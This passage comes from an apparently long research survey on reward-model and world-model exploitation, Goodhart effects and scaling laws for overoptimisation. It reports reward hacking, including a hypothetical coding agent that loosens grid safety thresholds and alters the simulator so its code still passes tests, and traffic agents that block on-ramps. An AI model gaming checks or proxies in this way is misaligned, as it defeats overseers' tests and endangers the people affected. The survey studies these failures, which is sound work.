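| Causal | The model has learned that two things go together, and the planner's own action breaks the link | Data from trying actions |
| Adversarial | Another agent learns how the score works and takes advantage of it | Defences that improve as fast as the other agent does |

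Regressional effects are the kind seen in the optimizer's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant think nobody can avoid these effects entirely, but the effects don't normally make additional search harmful.

Extremal effects have two causes. A model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, which looks accurate until the planner moves further along. Or the relationship itself may change. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings no longer predict damage properly. A larger network can fit the curve if it is visible in the data, but it can't learn that the gauge fails in strong winds from data collected in light winds.

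To illustrate causal effects, they imagine a planner that uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. If it builds many in one place, the windmills change the wind, and the model's previously correct predictions fail. A world model trained mostly by watching, as LeCun proposes, seems especially vulnerable to this problem, because recordings show what usually happens together but may not show what an action would change.

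The usual example of adversarial effects is a story from colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A planner faces a similar problem when other people or AI systems know how it makes decisions. Better predictions help less here, because those people or systems can change their behaviour in response.

The strongest case that exploitation grows rests on the last three kinds, since more data of the same sort may not reduce them. But Bakshi and Bose's drawer task is a reason not to assume this. The arm exploited a part of the workspace that was missing from the training data, which is an extremal effect, and four times as many ordinary labels still raised the planner's return substantially.

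### Why every imperfect world model reverses some choices

Models differ in whether they have rare errors or heavy tails, but the ranking theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers every imperfect model of a world with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with all the policies that differ from it slightly in any direction. Trivial cases aside, if a model's ranking of such a set doesn't exactly match the true ranking, the model must reverse the order of at least one pair of policies.

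Limiting the planner to good policies doesn't avoid this, because the set of policies whose return is within any positive distance of the best also contains an open subset. So does the set of nearly deterministic policies.

Skalse and colleagues had already proved the equivalent result for reward models, but their proof doesn't apply to world models because it relies on a policy's value being linear in the rewards. With fixed dynamics, a policy visits each state a fixed number of times on average, after discounting. To get the policy's value, you multiply its visits to each state by the reward there and add up the results. Changing the rewards doesn't change the visits, so doubling every reward doubles the value.

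Changing the dynamics changes how often the agent visits each state, so returns generally aren't linear in the transition probabilities. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step until it leaves a state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Its expected discounted return is 1.8 if it has a 0.5 chance of staying at each step, and 5.3 if it has a 0.9 chance. At 0.7, halfway between those probabilities, the return is 2.7, which is below the 3.5 midpoint of the two returns. Transition probabilities also can't be freely added and negated as rewards can, because they can't be negative and must add up to 1.

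Bhamidipaty and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at how value changes with the policy. For any fixed rewards and dynamics, value is one polynomial in the policy's action probabilities divided by another, so it is smooth and very regular. If a small change to a policy raises its value in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the open subset, the two values always rise and fall together, so they must rank the policies identically, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

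This result is a weak argument about scale because it applies to terrible and nearly perfect models alike. It shows that a reversal exists, but not that the reversal is large or that a planner would find it. If both policies are within 0.01 of the best real return, choosing the worse one lowers the real return by at most 0.01. Bhamidipaty and colleagues themselves think that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter much for safety, and their safe-horizon theorem limits how large a reversal can be.

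### When a capable agent has a fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) focuses mainly on the size of the damage. It considers an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under a fixed proxy objective. The objective scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. In one example, a coding agent maintains software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests, and the grid is now at serious risk of a blackout.

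They compare an agent's performance with two reference levels. The first is the best an agent could do if it knew nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably just fall over. The second is the best result of competently pursuing an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes, which they expect to be far worse. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold they set between these levels.

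Under their assumptions, a designer can stay above the threshold only by supplying at least this many bits of information about what they want:

(1/p) · D(v ‖ u)

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to achieve if it tried. The threshold is v, and u is the value of pursuing an unrelated objective plus half a standard deviation. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability u. It is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. Most safe outcomes will be impossible in the agent's actual environment, so the designer has to specify about 1/p of them.

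Suppose v is 0.5, u is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the designer has to supply about 4 billion bits. A person who picks the better of two answers supplies at most one bit, so supplying that many would take at least 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure for a coding agent is much higher. They guess that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

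Acting at random is safe in this setting, and the danger comes from the agent's competence. But Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even very little information is enough for some proxy reward to make the agent useful, provided that a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to its uninformed starting behaviour. More optimisation would therefore help at first and do harm later. Yudkowsky also suggests "mild optimization" as a remedy, though he expects a strong optimiser to find any loophole in the definition of mild.

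The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, so generalisation can't help the designer. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into independent groups, where all outcomes in a group are equally good. They argue that the number of bits could remain enormous, because a group may be no easier to reach than a single outcome. But a learned reward model can also generalise between groups, much as Grace's face generator learns from photographs of other people that faces have noses. The theorem doesn't cover that kind of learning, so I would treat the billions of bits as a result about the least favourable case.

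The agent in the theorem also knows its environment almost perfectly, so its errors are all in the reward, not the dynamics. The theorem is therefore no evidence that planners exploit world-model errors more as they scale. A poor dynamics model might even protect people here, because the agent would fail to bring about the extreme outcomes its objective favours. The worrying case is an agent whose dynamics model and planner improve while its reward model stays the same.

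The objective is also fixed before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could do better by continually updating its idea of what people want, for instance by asking them about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the same researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) later proposed a new way to measure how bad an outcome is, using two reference levels. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to their preferences. In the building game Minecraft, that might mean random blocks or empty air where a player's city would have stood. The researchers reject comparison with a highly competent agent that pursues an unrelated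 goal, because the result would depend on what such an agent happened to achieve in a given environment.

An agent's degree of catastrophe is the fraction of the distance it falls from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. In the researchers' example of a 48-by-48 grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has a degree of about one half. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but its degree is close to zero. This scale also helps explain why a wrongly ranked pair of policies is weak evidence of danger. The researchers point out that such an error in a proxy reward doesn't show whether the policy the agent ends up with is beneficial or harmful, and the same is true of a world model.

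The strongest case that exploitation grows comes from rare errors, which the definition can hide because it measures expected performance. Suppose an agent on the grid falls to the orthogonal value in 1% of deployments and does 10% better than the baseline in the rest. Its expected performance is about 8.5, so by this measure deploying it is beneficial.

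## The case that the outcome depends on which grows faster

Some researchers see no fixed trend in exploitation as models and planners scale. In their view, more search improves real results only up to a limit set by the model's quality, and beyond that it is wasted or does harm. A better model raises the limit, so exploitation shrinks if models improve fast enough to keep ahead of the growth in search and grows if they don't. The outcome therefore depends on how much a given improvement in the model raises the limit.

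### Why a poor model calls for a shorter horizon

An early version of this view concerns how far ahead a planner looks. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the evaluation horizon, which is part of the task and determines how much distant rewards count, from the planning horizon, which is a setting of the planner. With a perfect model, the only reason to shorten the planning horizon is to save computing time. But they show that when the model is estimated from limited data, a shorter planning horizon can lead to better decisions even if computing time is not a constraint.

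Their explanation is that a longer horizon effectively gives the planner more policies to choose among. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so if the planner knows the rewards, one policy is best (ties aside), whatever errors it makes about what happens next. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible dynamics, and Jiang and colleagues prove that none drop out. If some dynamics make a policy best at a short horizon, a slowed-down version, in which the agent sometimes stays where it is, makes the same policy best at a longer one. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies can be optimal when the horizon is long enough. Noise in the data then helps to decide which of them looks best, much as a very flexible curve bends to fit the noise in a small sample.

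They also bound the loss, which is the value an agent gives up by not following the best policy. Let H be the planner's effective horizon, H₀ the task's, and n the number of times the data sample each action in each state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is very likely to be at most

(H₀ − H) + 2H² · √(L / 2n)

where L is a logarithm that grows slowly with the number of states, actions and policies in contention. The left-hand term is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, and the right-hand term is the cost of trusting the model. If L is roughly constant, the sum is smallest at H = ¼√(2n/L), so looking ten times further ahead takes about 100 times as much data. The bound is too loose for anyone to set a horizon with it. For the 10-state world with H₀ = 100 and 10,000 samples of everything, it recommends about 10 steps but still allows a loss of 95 out of a possible 100.

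The experiments support the direction of the result. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds of this size, evaluated every policy at γ = 0.99, and varied the amount of data and the planning horizon. The best planning γ rose with the data, but even with 50 recorded trajectories it averaged no more than about 0.65, a horizon of roughly three steps. These worlds favor short horizons, though, because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states and the effects of a choice fade within a few steps. A three-step planner would be useless in a maze with a distant goal.

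They found the same pattern in tree search on RockSample, a simulated exploration task. The search had an accurate simulator but could only sample from it, so the sampled tree served as a rough model. An intermediate search depth always did best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated trajectories rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

Neural world models show a similar limit. *HaM-World* (2026) kept the trained models fixed and changed only how many steps ahead the planner looked. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's usual horizon of 6. Model error probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because longer plans are harder to search and the planner had the same number of samples for them.

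### A safe horizon for a given error

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for how far ahead a planner can look without risking a serious reversal. Its measure of model error, δ, is the largest total-variation error over all states and actions. Total variation is the biggest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any set of next states, so δ = 0.01 means that no such probability is off by more than one percentage point. The tolerated reversal, ε, applies to pairs of policies that the model and reality rank in opposite orders. A reversal exceeds the tolerance if the model prefers one policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal can exceed ε as long as the effective horizon is at most

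H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If ε = 1, the most that an agent can earn in one step, an error of δ = 0.01 gives H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11, and an error of 0.0001 gives H = (2 + √40,000)/2 = 101. As with the simpler version of the bound, making the error 100 times smaller makes the horizon about 10 times longer.

Some pair of models reaches the formula's limit exactly. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step until it leaves its starting state for good. One action always keeps it there, and the other makes it leave with probability 0.01. The model swaps the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, the better policy earns 11 and the worse one earns 10, so a planner that relies on the model earns exactly 1 less than it could. The model is nearly right about each step, and the loss builds up only because the same small error recurs.

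A fixed tolerance may be too strict for long horizons, because the total reward at stake grows with the horizon. With rewards of at most 1, the largest possible return equals the effective horizon. If the designer tolerates a reversal worth a tenth of that return, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/(9δ), and a given reduction in δ extends the horizon much more than it does under a fixed tolerance.

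| Largest error (δ) | Safe horizon if ε = 1 | Safe horizon if ε is a tenth of the largest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

When a model estimates its probabilities by counting, its errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. A horizon ten times as long then takes about 10,000 times as much data under the fixed tolerance and about 100 times as much under the proportional one, which matches the rate in Jiang and colleagues' bound. Either way, data has to grow much faster than the horizon.

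### How much optimisation a set of comparisons supports

For reward models, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out the exchange rate between training data and optimisation. In their model, every possible answer has a gold reward that comes independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given answer relevant with probability p. People have compared M pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the rewards. The optimised policy picks a relevant answer and may move at most K nats of KL divergence from a starting policy that ignores reward. Its average gain over the starting policy is at most

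σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

so the achievable gain scales roughly as √min(log M, K). The proof combines two separate limits.

1. The limit from K would apply even if the policy knew every reward. Under the starting policy, rewards follow a bell curve, and a standard inequality says that moving K nats away can raise the average by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The best choice of t gives σ√(2K).
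2. The limit from M would apply even if the policy could move as far as it liked. M comparisons mention at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the mentioned answers are relevant to a given prompt. Even a perfect ranking of them only lets the policy pick the best, and the largest of N draws from a bell curve averages at most σ√(2 ln N).

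Both limits hold, so the smaller one sets the bound. The bound is nearly achievable. If people compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, the data give the complete order of those answers. A policy that picks the best relevant one then comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and M are large.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like log M. With slower growth, the policy misses available gains, and with faster growth, it risks overoptimization. Ten times as much data supports about 2.3 (ln 10) more nats. In best-of-n, ten times as many candidates also adds about 2.3 nats, so the number of candidates should grow in proportion to the data. The table assumes that one answer in a hundred is relevant to a prompt (p = 0.01).

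| Comparisons (M) | Supported divergence (nats) | Largest possible gain | Best-of-n with that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 2.9σ | n ≈ 160 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.6σ | n ≈ 1,600 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ | n ≈ 16,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 4.7σ | n ≈ 160,000 |

This rate is far less favourable than the one in the optimistic case, where halving a small model error made up for raising the number of candidates to its 16th power. The two rates rest on different assumptions about generalisation. The optimistic case assumes that a better model is more accurate about every candidate, whereas in Aouad and colleagues' model a comparison is informative only about the answers compared, so new data helps by covering more answers. A real reward model lies somewhere between these extremes, and how well it generalises probably matters more than either formula.

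The theorem also doesn't imply that real reward ever falls. The proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so extra optimisation does no harm, as with Smith and Winkler's correction. The warning about overoptimisation is based on measurements, such as Gao and colleagues' curves and the paper's own experiments, which fit the predicted dependence on M closely.

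In these two results, considering ten times as many candidates requires ten times as much data, while planning over a horizon ten times longer requires at least 100 times as much. The bounds cover different kinds of model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that scaling a planner is more likely to outpace improvements in its model when the horizon grows than when the number of candidates grows.

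### Whether each model has a single limit

A limit on optimization is easiest to define if real reward rises to one peak and then falls. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that for best-of-n and similar methods, real reward follows one of four patterns as optimization increases: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, or a fall followed by a rise. When there is a peak, they call its position the hacking threshold, and they offer an algorithm that finds it from examples with both proxy and true scores.

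Their theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers whose proxy score lies between the 50th and 70th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-n then earns 0.20 on average with one candidate, 0.24 with two, 0.04 with ten and 0.63 with a thousand. The result holds if true reward rises and then falls at most once as the proxy score increases. Developers can't assume that performance will keep dropping once it starts to drop, or that a planner is safe at every lower setting because it passes one test at high search.

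Marklund and colleagues find that even a proxy with very little information can be useful under limited optimisation pressure, a result they call Goldilocks' law. They don't show how the best pressure changes as the information increases, which a developer scaling both would need to know.

### Worst-case error and average error

The main weakness of the safe-horizon formula is that δ is a worst-case error, while scaling laws for training usually track average error. Suppose a model is completely wrong about one state-action pair in a million and perfect everywhere else. Its average error is one in a million, but δ = 1, and the formula gives a safe horizon of 2 steps for ε = 1. A model ten times larger that made a tenth as many such mistakes would have the same safe horizon. Inferring a safe amount of search from a falling training loss therefore requires knowing something about the worst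 errors.

The worst error may also be irrelevant, because the planner might never reach it or it might not affect which policy is better. One example in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has δ = 0.14 and no reversals, because the model blurs every prediction in the same way and preserves the order of the policies being compared. In another, with δ = 0.64 and an effective horizon of 10, the largest reversal is 4.35, while the formula allows 8.52.

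Average one-step error can be misleading too. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of one world model, LeWorldModel, on a simulated navigation task, using the same planner and episodes. The version with the lowest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals with both search budgets tested. A possible reason is that a more accurate model gives sharper scores, which push the planner towards extreme actions. The versions also differed in how much past context they used, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

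*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a study of the same kind of system, suggests that the fault may lie outside the dynamics model. Its planner's success rate fell from 94% to 26% as the goal moved from 25 to 100 steps away. When the planner instead scored plans by a learned estimate of how reachable the goal was, it succeeded 98% of the time at both distances, and the most accurate predictor became the best long-range planner. But with another version of the model, whose predictions drifted further from real states, the learned score led to 34% success, compared with 70% for a simpler score based on position. A learned score can therefore cause planning to fail when the dynamics model gives it unfamiliar states.

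A planner can use error information better by varying its horizon from state to state. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) train an agent to estimate how much model error builds up around each state and to plan further ahead where that estimate is low. This made policy learning significantly more efficient than their baselines. The method keeps one bad region from shortening every plan, but it relies on another learned estimate.

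Another way is to restrict the planner to situations that the average covers. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure the correlation r between proxy and true reward in the situations visited by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They use the χ² divergence to measure how far a new policy has moved from the base policy. To compute it, they divide each situation's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy, average this ratio over the situations the new policy visits, and subtract 1. The true reward can't fall below the base policy's if the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, is at least √((1 − r²)·χ²). For a gain of one standard deviation, the theorem allows a χ² of up to about 5 at r = 0.9, 50 at r = 0.99 and 500 at r = 0.999.

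This guarantee needs only average accuracy because χ² penalises rare situations so heavily. Under the power-law scores discussed earlier, a policy could give answers scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but its χ² divergence would be about 100,000. In a traffic simulator where the proxy was average speed, an unrestricted policy blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster, which made the true penalty for commuting time 25 times the base policy's. With a χ² limit, the penalty was about half the base policy's.

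Such guarantees reduce performance. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure a proxy's quality by the angle between it and the true reward. Given an upper limit on this angle, their rule stops optimisation before any true reward within that limit could start to fall. A more accurate proxy has a smaller angle, so optimisation can continue for longer. In their small simulated worlds, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A developer under commercial pressure may well prefer the extra reward and accept the risk.

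### Four questions that separate the three views

The three views share much of the same mathematics but make different assumptions about real errors. They lead to different predictions on four factual questions.

| Question | If exploitation shrinks with scale | If exploitation grows with scale | If it depends on the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do larger reward models withstand more optimisation? | Yes, by more than planners are likely to use | Somewhat, but stronger optimisers still get past the turning point | Yes, at a rate that developers can measure and compare with the planner's growth |
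| Does more search hurt when the model is fixed? | Rarely, and not by much | Yes, once search is strong enough to find the large errors | Yes, beyond a limit that a better model raises |
| Do planners exploit larger dynamics models less? | Yes, because the errors become smaller everywhere | Not reliably, because some errors remain wherever data is missing | Yes, unless the planner's horizon or search budget grows too quickly |
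| Do weak points survive scale? | Few do, and ordinary planners don't find them | Yes, and stronger search finds them | Some do, and what matters is whether the cost of finding them rises faster than search budgets |

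## Do larger reward models withstand stronger optimisation?

The first of the four questions has the most direct evidence, because researchers can vary a reward model's size, its training data and the optimisation pressure on it separately. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022 with language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

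They then optimised the answers of a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy in many small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. With both methods, the gold reward rose and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing.

One of their prompts was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 answers to choose from, the 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model also scored it well (0.48). With 100, the proxy's top-scoring answer was about a tornado full of debris, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model gave the tornado −0.34. With 30,000, the proxy's top-scoring answer was a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and the gold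 score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged across questions.

### Two laws and their peaks

The averages fit two simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and let R be the gain in gold reward. Then

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

where log is the natural logarithm and α and β are constants fitted to each experiment. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial, not by deriving them from a theory. But they settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

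Gold reward peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β·d. Optimising past the peak erases the whole gain at four times the peak's KL divergence under best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning.

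The two constants roughly separate two of the Goodhart effects described earlier. The proxy reward rises approximately in a straight line with d, and the amount by which α falls short of that line's slope measures regressional effects, the part of the score that is luck. The researchers attribute β mostly to extremal effects, which come from answers unlike the proxy's training data. The shortfall in α therefore leaves the planner with less reward than it expects, and β eventually makes further search harmful.

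A small fall in β extends the safe range a long way. The values in the table are invented for illustration.

| Method | α | β | KL divergence at the peak | Gold gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 6.3 nats (n ≈ 1,400) | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.16 | 9.8 nats (n ≈ 47,000) | 1.56 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.50 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 20.1 nats | 1.79 |

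Cutting β by a fifth lets best-of-n use about 34 times as many candidates before it does harm, but raises the best achievable gain by only a quarter. Values in the KL column are not comparable measures of optimisation across methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement.

### What each kind of scaling did

Gao and colleagues changed the proxy's size, its data and the policy's size in separate experiments.

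With the policy and the data fixed, larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so the benefit of a larger proxy came almost entirely through β. β fell by a roughly constant amount each time the parameter count grew by a given factor, which the researchers interpreted as a smooth improvement in robustness. That trend can't continue indefinitely, because β would reach zero at some finite size and overoptimization would vanish, so it isn't a reliable guide to proxies thousands of times larger than those tested.

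More training data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below it, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Larger proxies did not pass the threshold with much less data, although OpenAI's other internal results conflicted with this finding. Repeating the same data made little difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

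The most important result for joint scaling is that a larger policy did not find the proxy's errors sooner than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The proxy had 12 million parameters, 500 times fewer than the larger policy, and a proxy with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but only because its answers were better to begin with.

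If this held in general, developers could safely enlarge the policy without enlarging the reward model at the same rate. The researchers suggest that optimisation with a reward model may resemble updating a prior on new evidence. On this view, a larger policy is a more accurate prior over what people write and isn't especially good at finding loopholes. The optimistic case relies on a good policy prior protecting a planner in the same way.

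The evidence is thin, though. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes. They also say their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for models that can. The gold reward was itself the output of a network, so the experiments could not capture differences between labels and what people want. A planner can also be made stronger by giving it a larger search budget instead of a larger policy, and in every curve in the study, more search against a fixed proxy eventually lowers the gold reward.

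They also tested a KL penalty. It raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so it worked much like stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Collecting fresh labels

Developers can also retrain the reward model on the new policy's answers and continue from there. Suppose they cover a total distance d in k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) under the reinforcement-learning law. Adding up the k rounds gives

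R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so fresh labels add βd log k to the gold reward. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round that stops at the peak earns 1.36, and splitting the same distance into four rounds earns 3.24.

The formula also implies that each of the four rounds could go as far as the single round did, for a total of four times 1.36. In this optimistic case, the safe amount of optimisation grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expect it to fail when k is large. New labels also leave the α term unchanged, so they don't reduce the regressional loss. They help only if the labellers can still tell good answers from bad ones after several rounds, which is harder to assume when the policy is more capable than its labellers.

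### More data and a larger gold model

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A single 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. The same policy then wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

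The peak reward grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, as their theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, a curve of this form explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Growth is clearly slow, but its exact form is uncertain because log M without the square root fitted almost as well (99.0%). On the fitted √log M curve, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak reward by a certain amount, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

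Larger proxies and a different optimisation method produced curves of the same shape. So did noisy labels, which disagreed with the noiseless ones in about a third of cases, though the fit was looser. The set-up made the proxies' task easier because the same policy supplied both their training answers and all the answers they later judged. A policy that changes during reinforcement learning would produce answers less like the ones they were trained on. Aouad and colleagues did not vary the policy, so their results cover scaling the reward model but not the policy.

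### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now train policies without a separate reward model. They use direct preference optimisation or related methods, which train the policy directly on comparisons between answers to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to a reference policy. The ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy then serves as a reward. Because the policy and its implicit reward model are the same network, enlarging it strengthens both.

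Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used three direct alignment algorithms, each with seven strengths of the penalty that keeps the policy near its reference, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with ones in the dataset. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Many models performed best after a quarter of the training data and got worse with the rest.

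The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest was much less prone to it. With one of the algorithms, the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no overoptimisation. The smaller models also relied more on summary length as a sign of quality, a crude cue that fails when a policy optimises for it.

This is evidence that exploitation can shrink when model and planner grow together, but the planner may not have become stronger in the relevant sense. At the same penalty settings, the smallest model moved much further from its reference than the larger ones, so the larger models faced less optimisation as well as resisting it better. Within any one size, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons and the quality of the policy's summaries.

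### Scaling the policy and the reward model together

In an early case of joint scaling at Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), the policy was enlarged along with the reward model, as Gao and colleagues point out. Bai's team also checked for exploitation by training two reward models on separate halves of their data, optimising a policy against one and scoring it with the other. The two scores drifted apart as optimisation went on, and larger reward models were more robust. However, the two reward models may make some of the same errors, which this test can miss.

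The closest thing to a systematic study is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which used language models as judges to pick the better of two stories. It varied the judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the policies from 0.6 to 8 billion, though not in every combination. Each policy wrote new stories throughout training and learned from the judge's choice in each pair. A 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories, supplied the gold ratings.

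Larger judges gave better policies, and increasing the judge's size still helped when it was already larger than the policy it was training. The benefit was clearest for judges that only named the winner, and less consistent for "thinking" judges, which wrote out their reasoning first.

The thinking judges were more accurate than the plain judges on the fixed test set at every size, but the plain judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one pair of runs with 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained by the plain judge peaked at a rating of 961, while the one trained by the thinking judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. Some half-trained thinking judges even produced better policies than the finished, more accurate ones. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with the same test loss withstand optimisation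 equally well. Raychev and colleagues' results are evidence against using test accuracy to predict this, at least for judges trained by different methods. A developer who scales up a reward model until its test accuracy looks sufficient may therefore still get one that withstands optimisation poorly.

Raychev and colleagues' results on policy size are mixed too. With plain judges, larger policies did better. With thinking judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but began to decline at around step 130 of training, compared with around step 320 for the 4-billion one. That looks like a stronger planner finding the judge's errors sooner, which Gao and colleagues did not see. The two findings are hard to compare because Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence and Raychev and colleagues by training step. They could be reconciled if the larger policy moved away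 from its starting point faster, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it moved less far in the same number of steps.

The gold ratings warrant some caution. The gold model agreed with Reddit votes 79% of the time on human stories, and nobody knows how well it judges the unusual stories that an optimised policy writes. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

### Sudden jumps in exploitation

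All of these curves are smooth, so a developer could extrapolate them from a few points, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases where extrapolation would go badly wrong. They trained agents in four simulated settings, including traffic control and managing a patient's blood sugar, with plausible but flawed reward formulas. They made the agents more capable by enlarging their networks, training them for longer, giving them finer control over their actions or improving their observations.

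More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and in some settings the change was abrupt. In a traffic task like the one Laidlaw and colleagues used, agents with small networks merged onto the highway sensibly. Agents with networks beyond a certain size learned to block the on-ramp, and the true reward dropped sharply.

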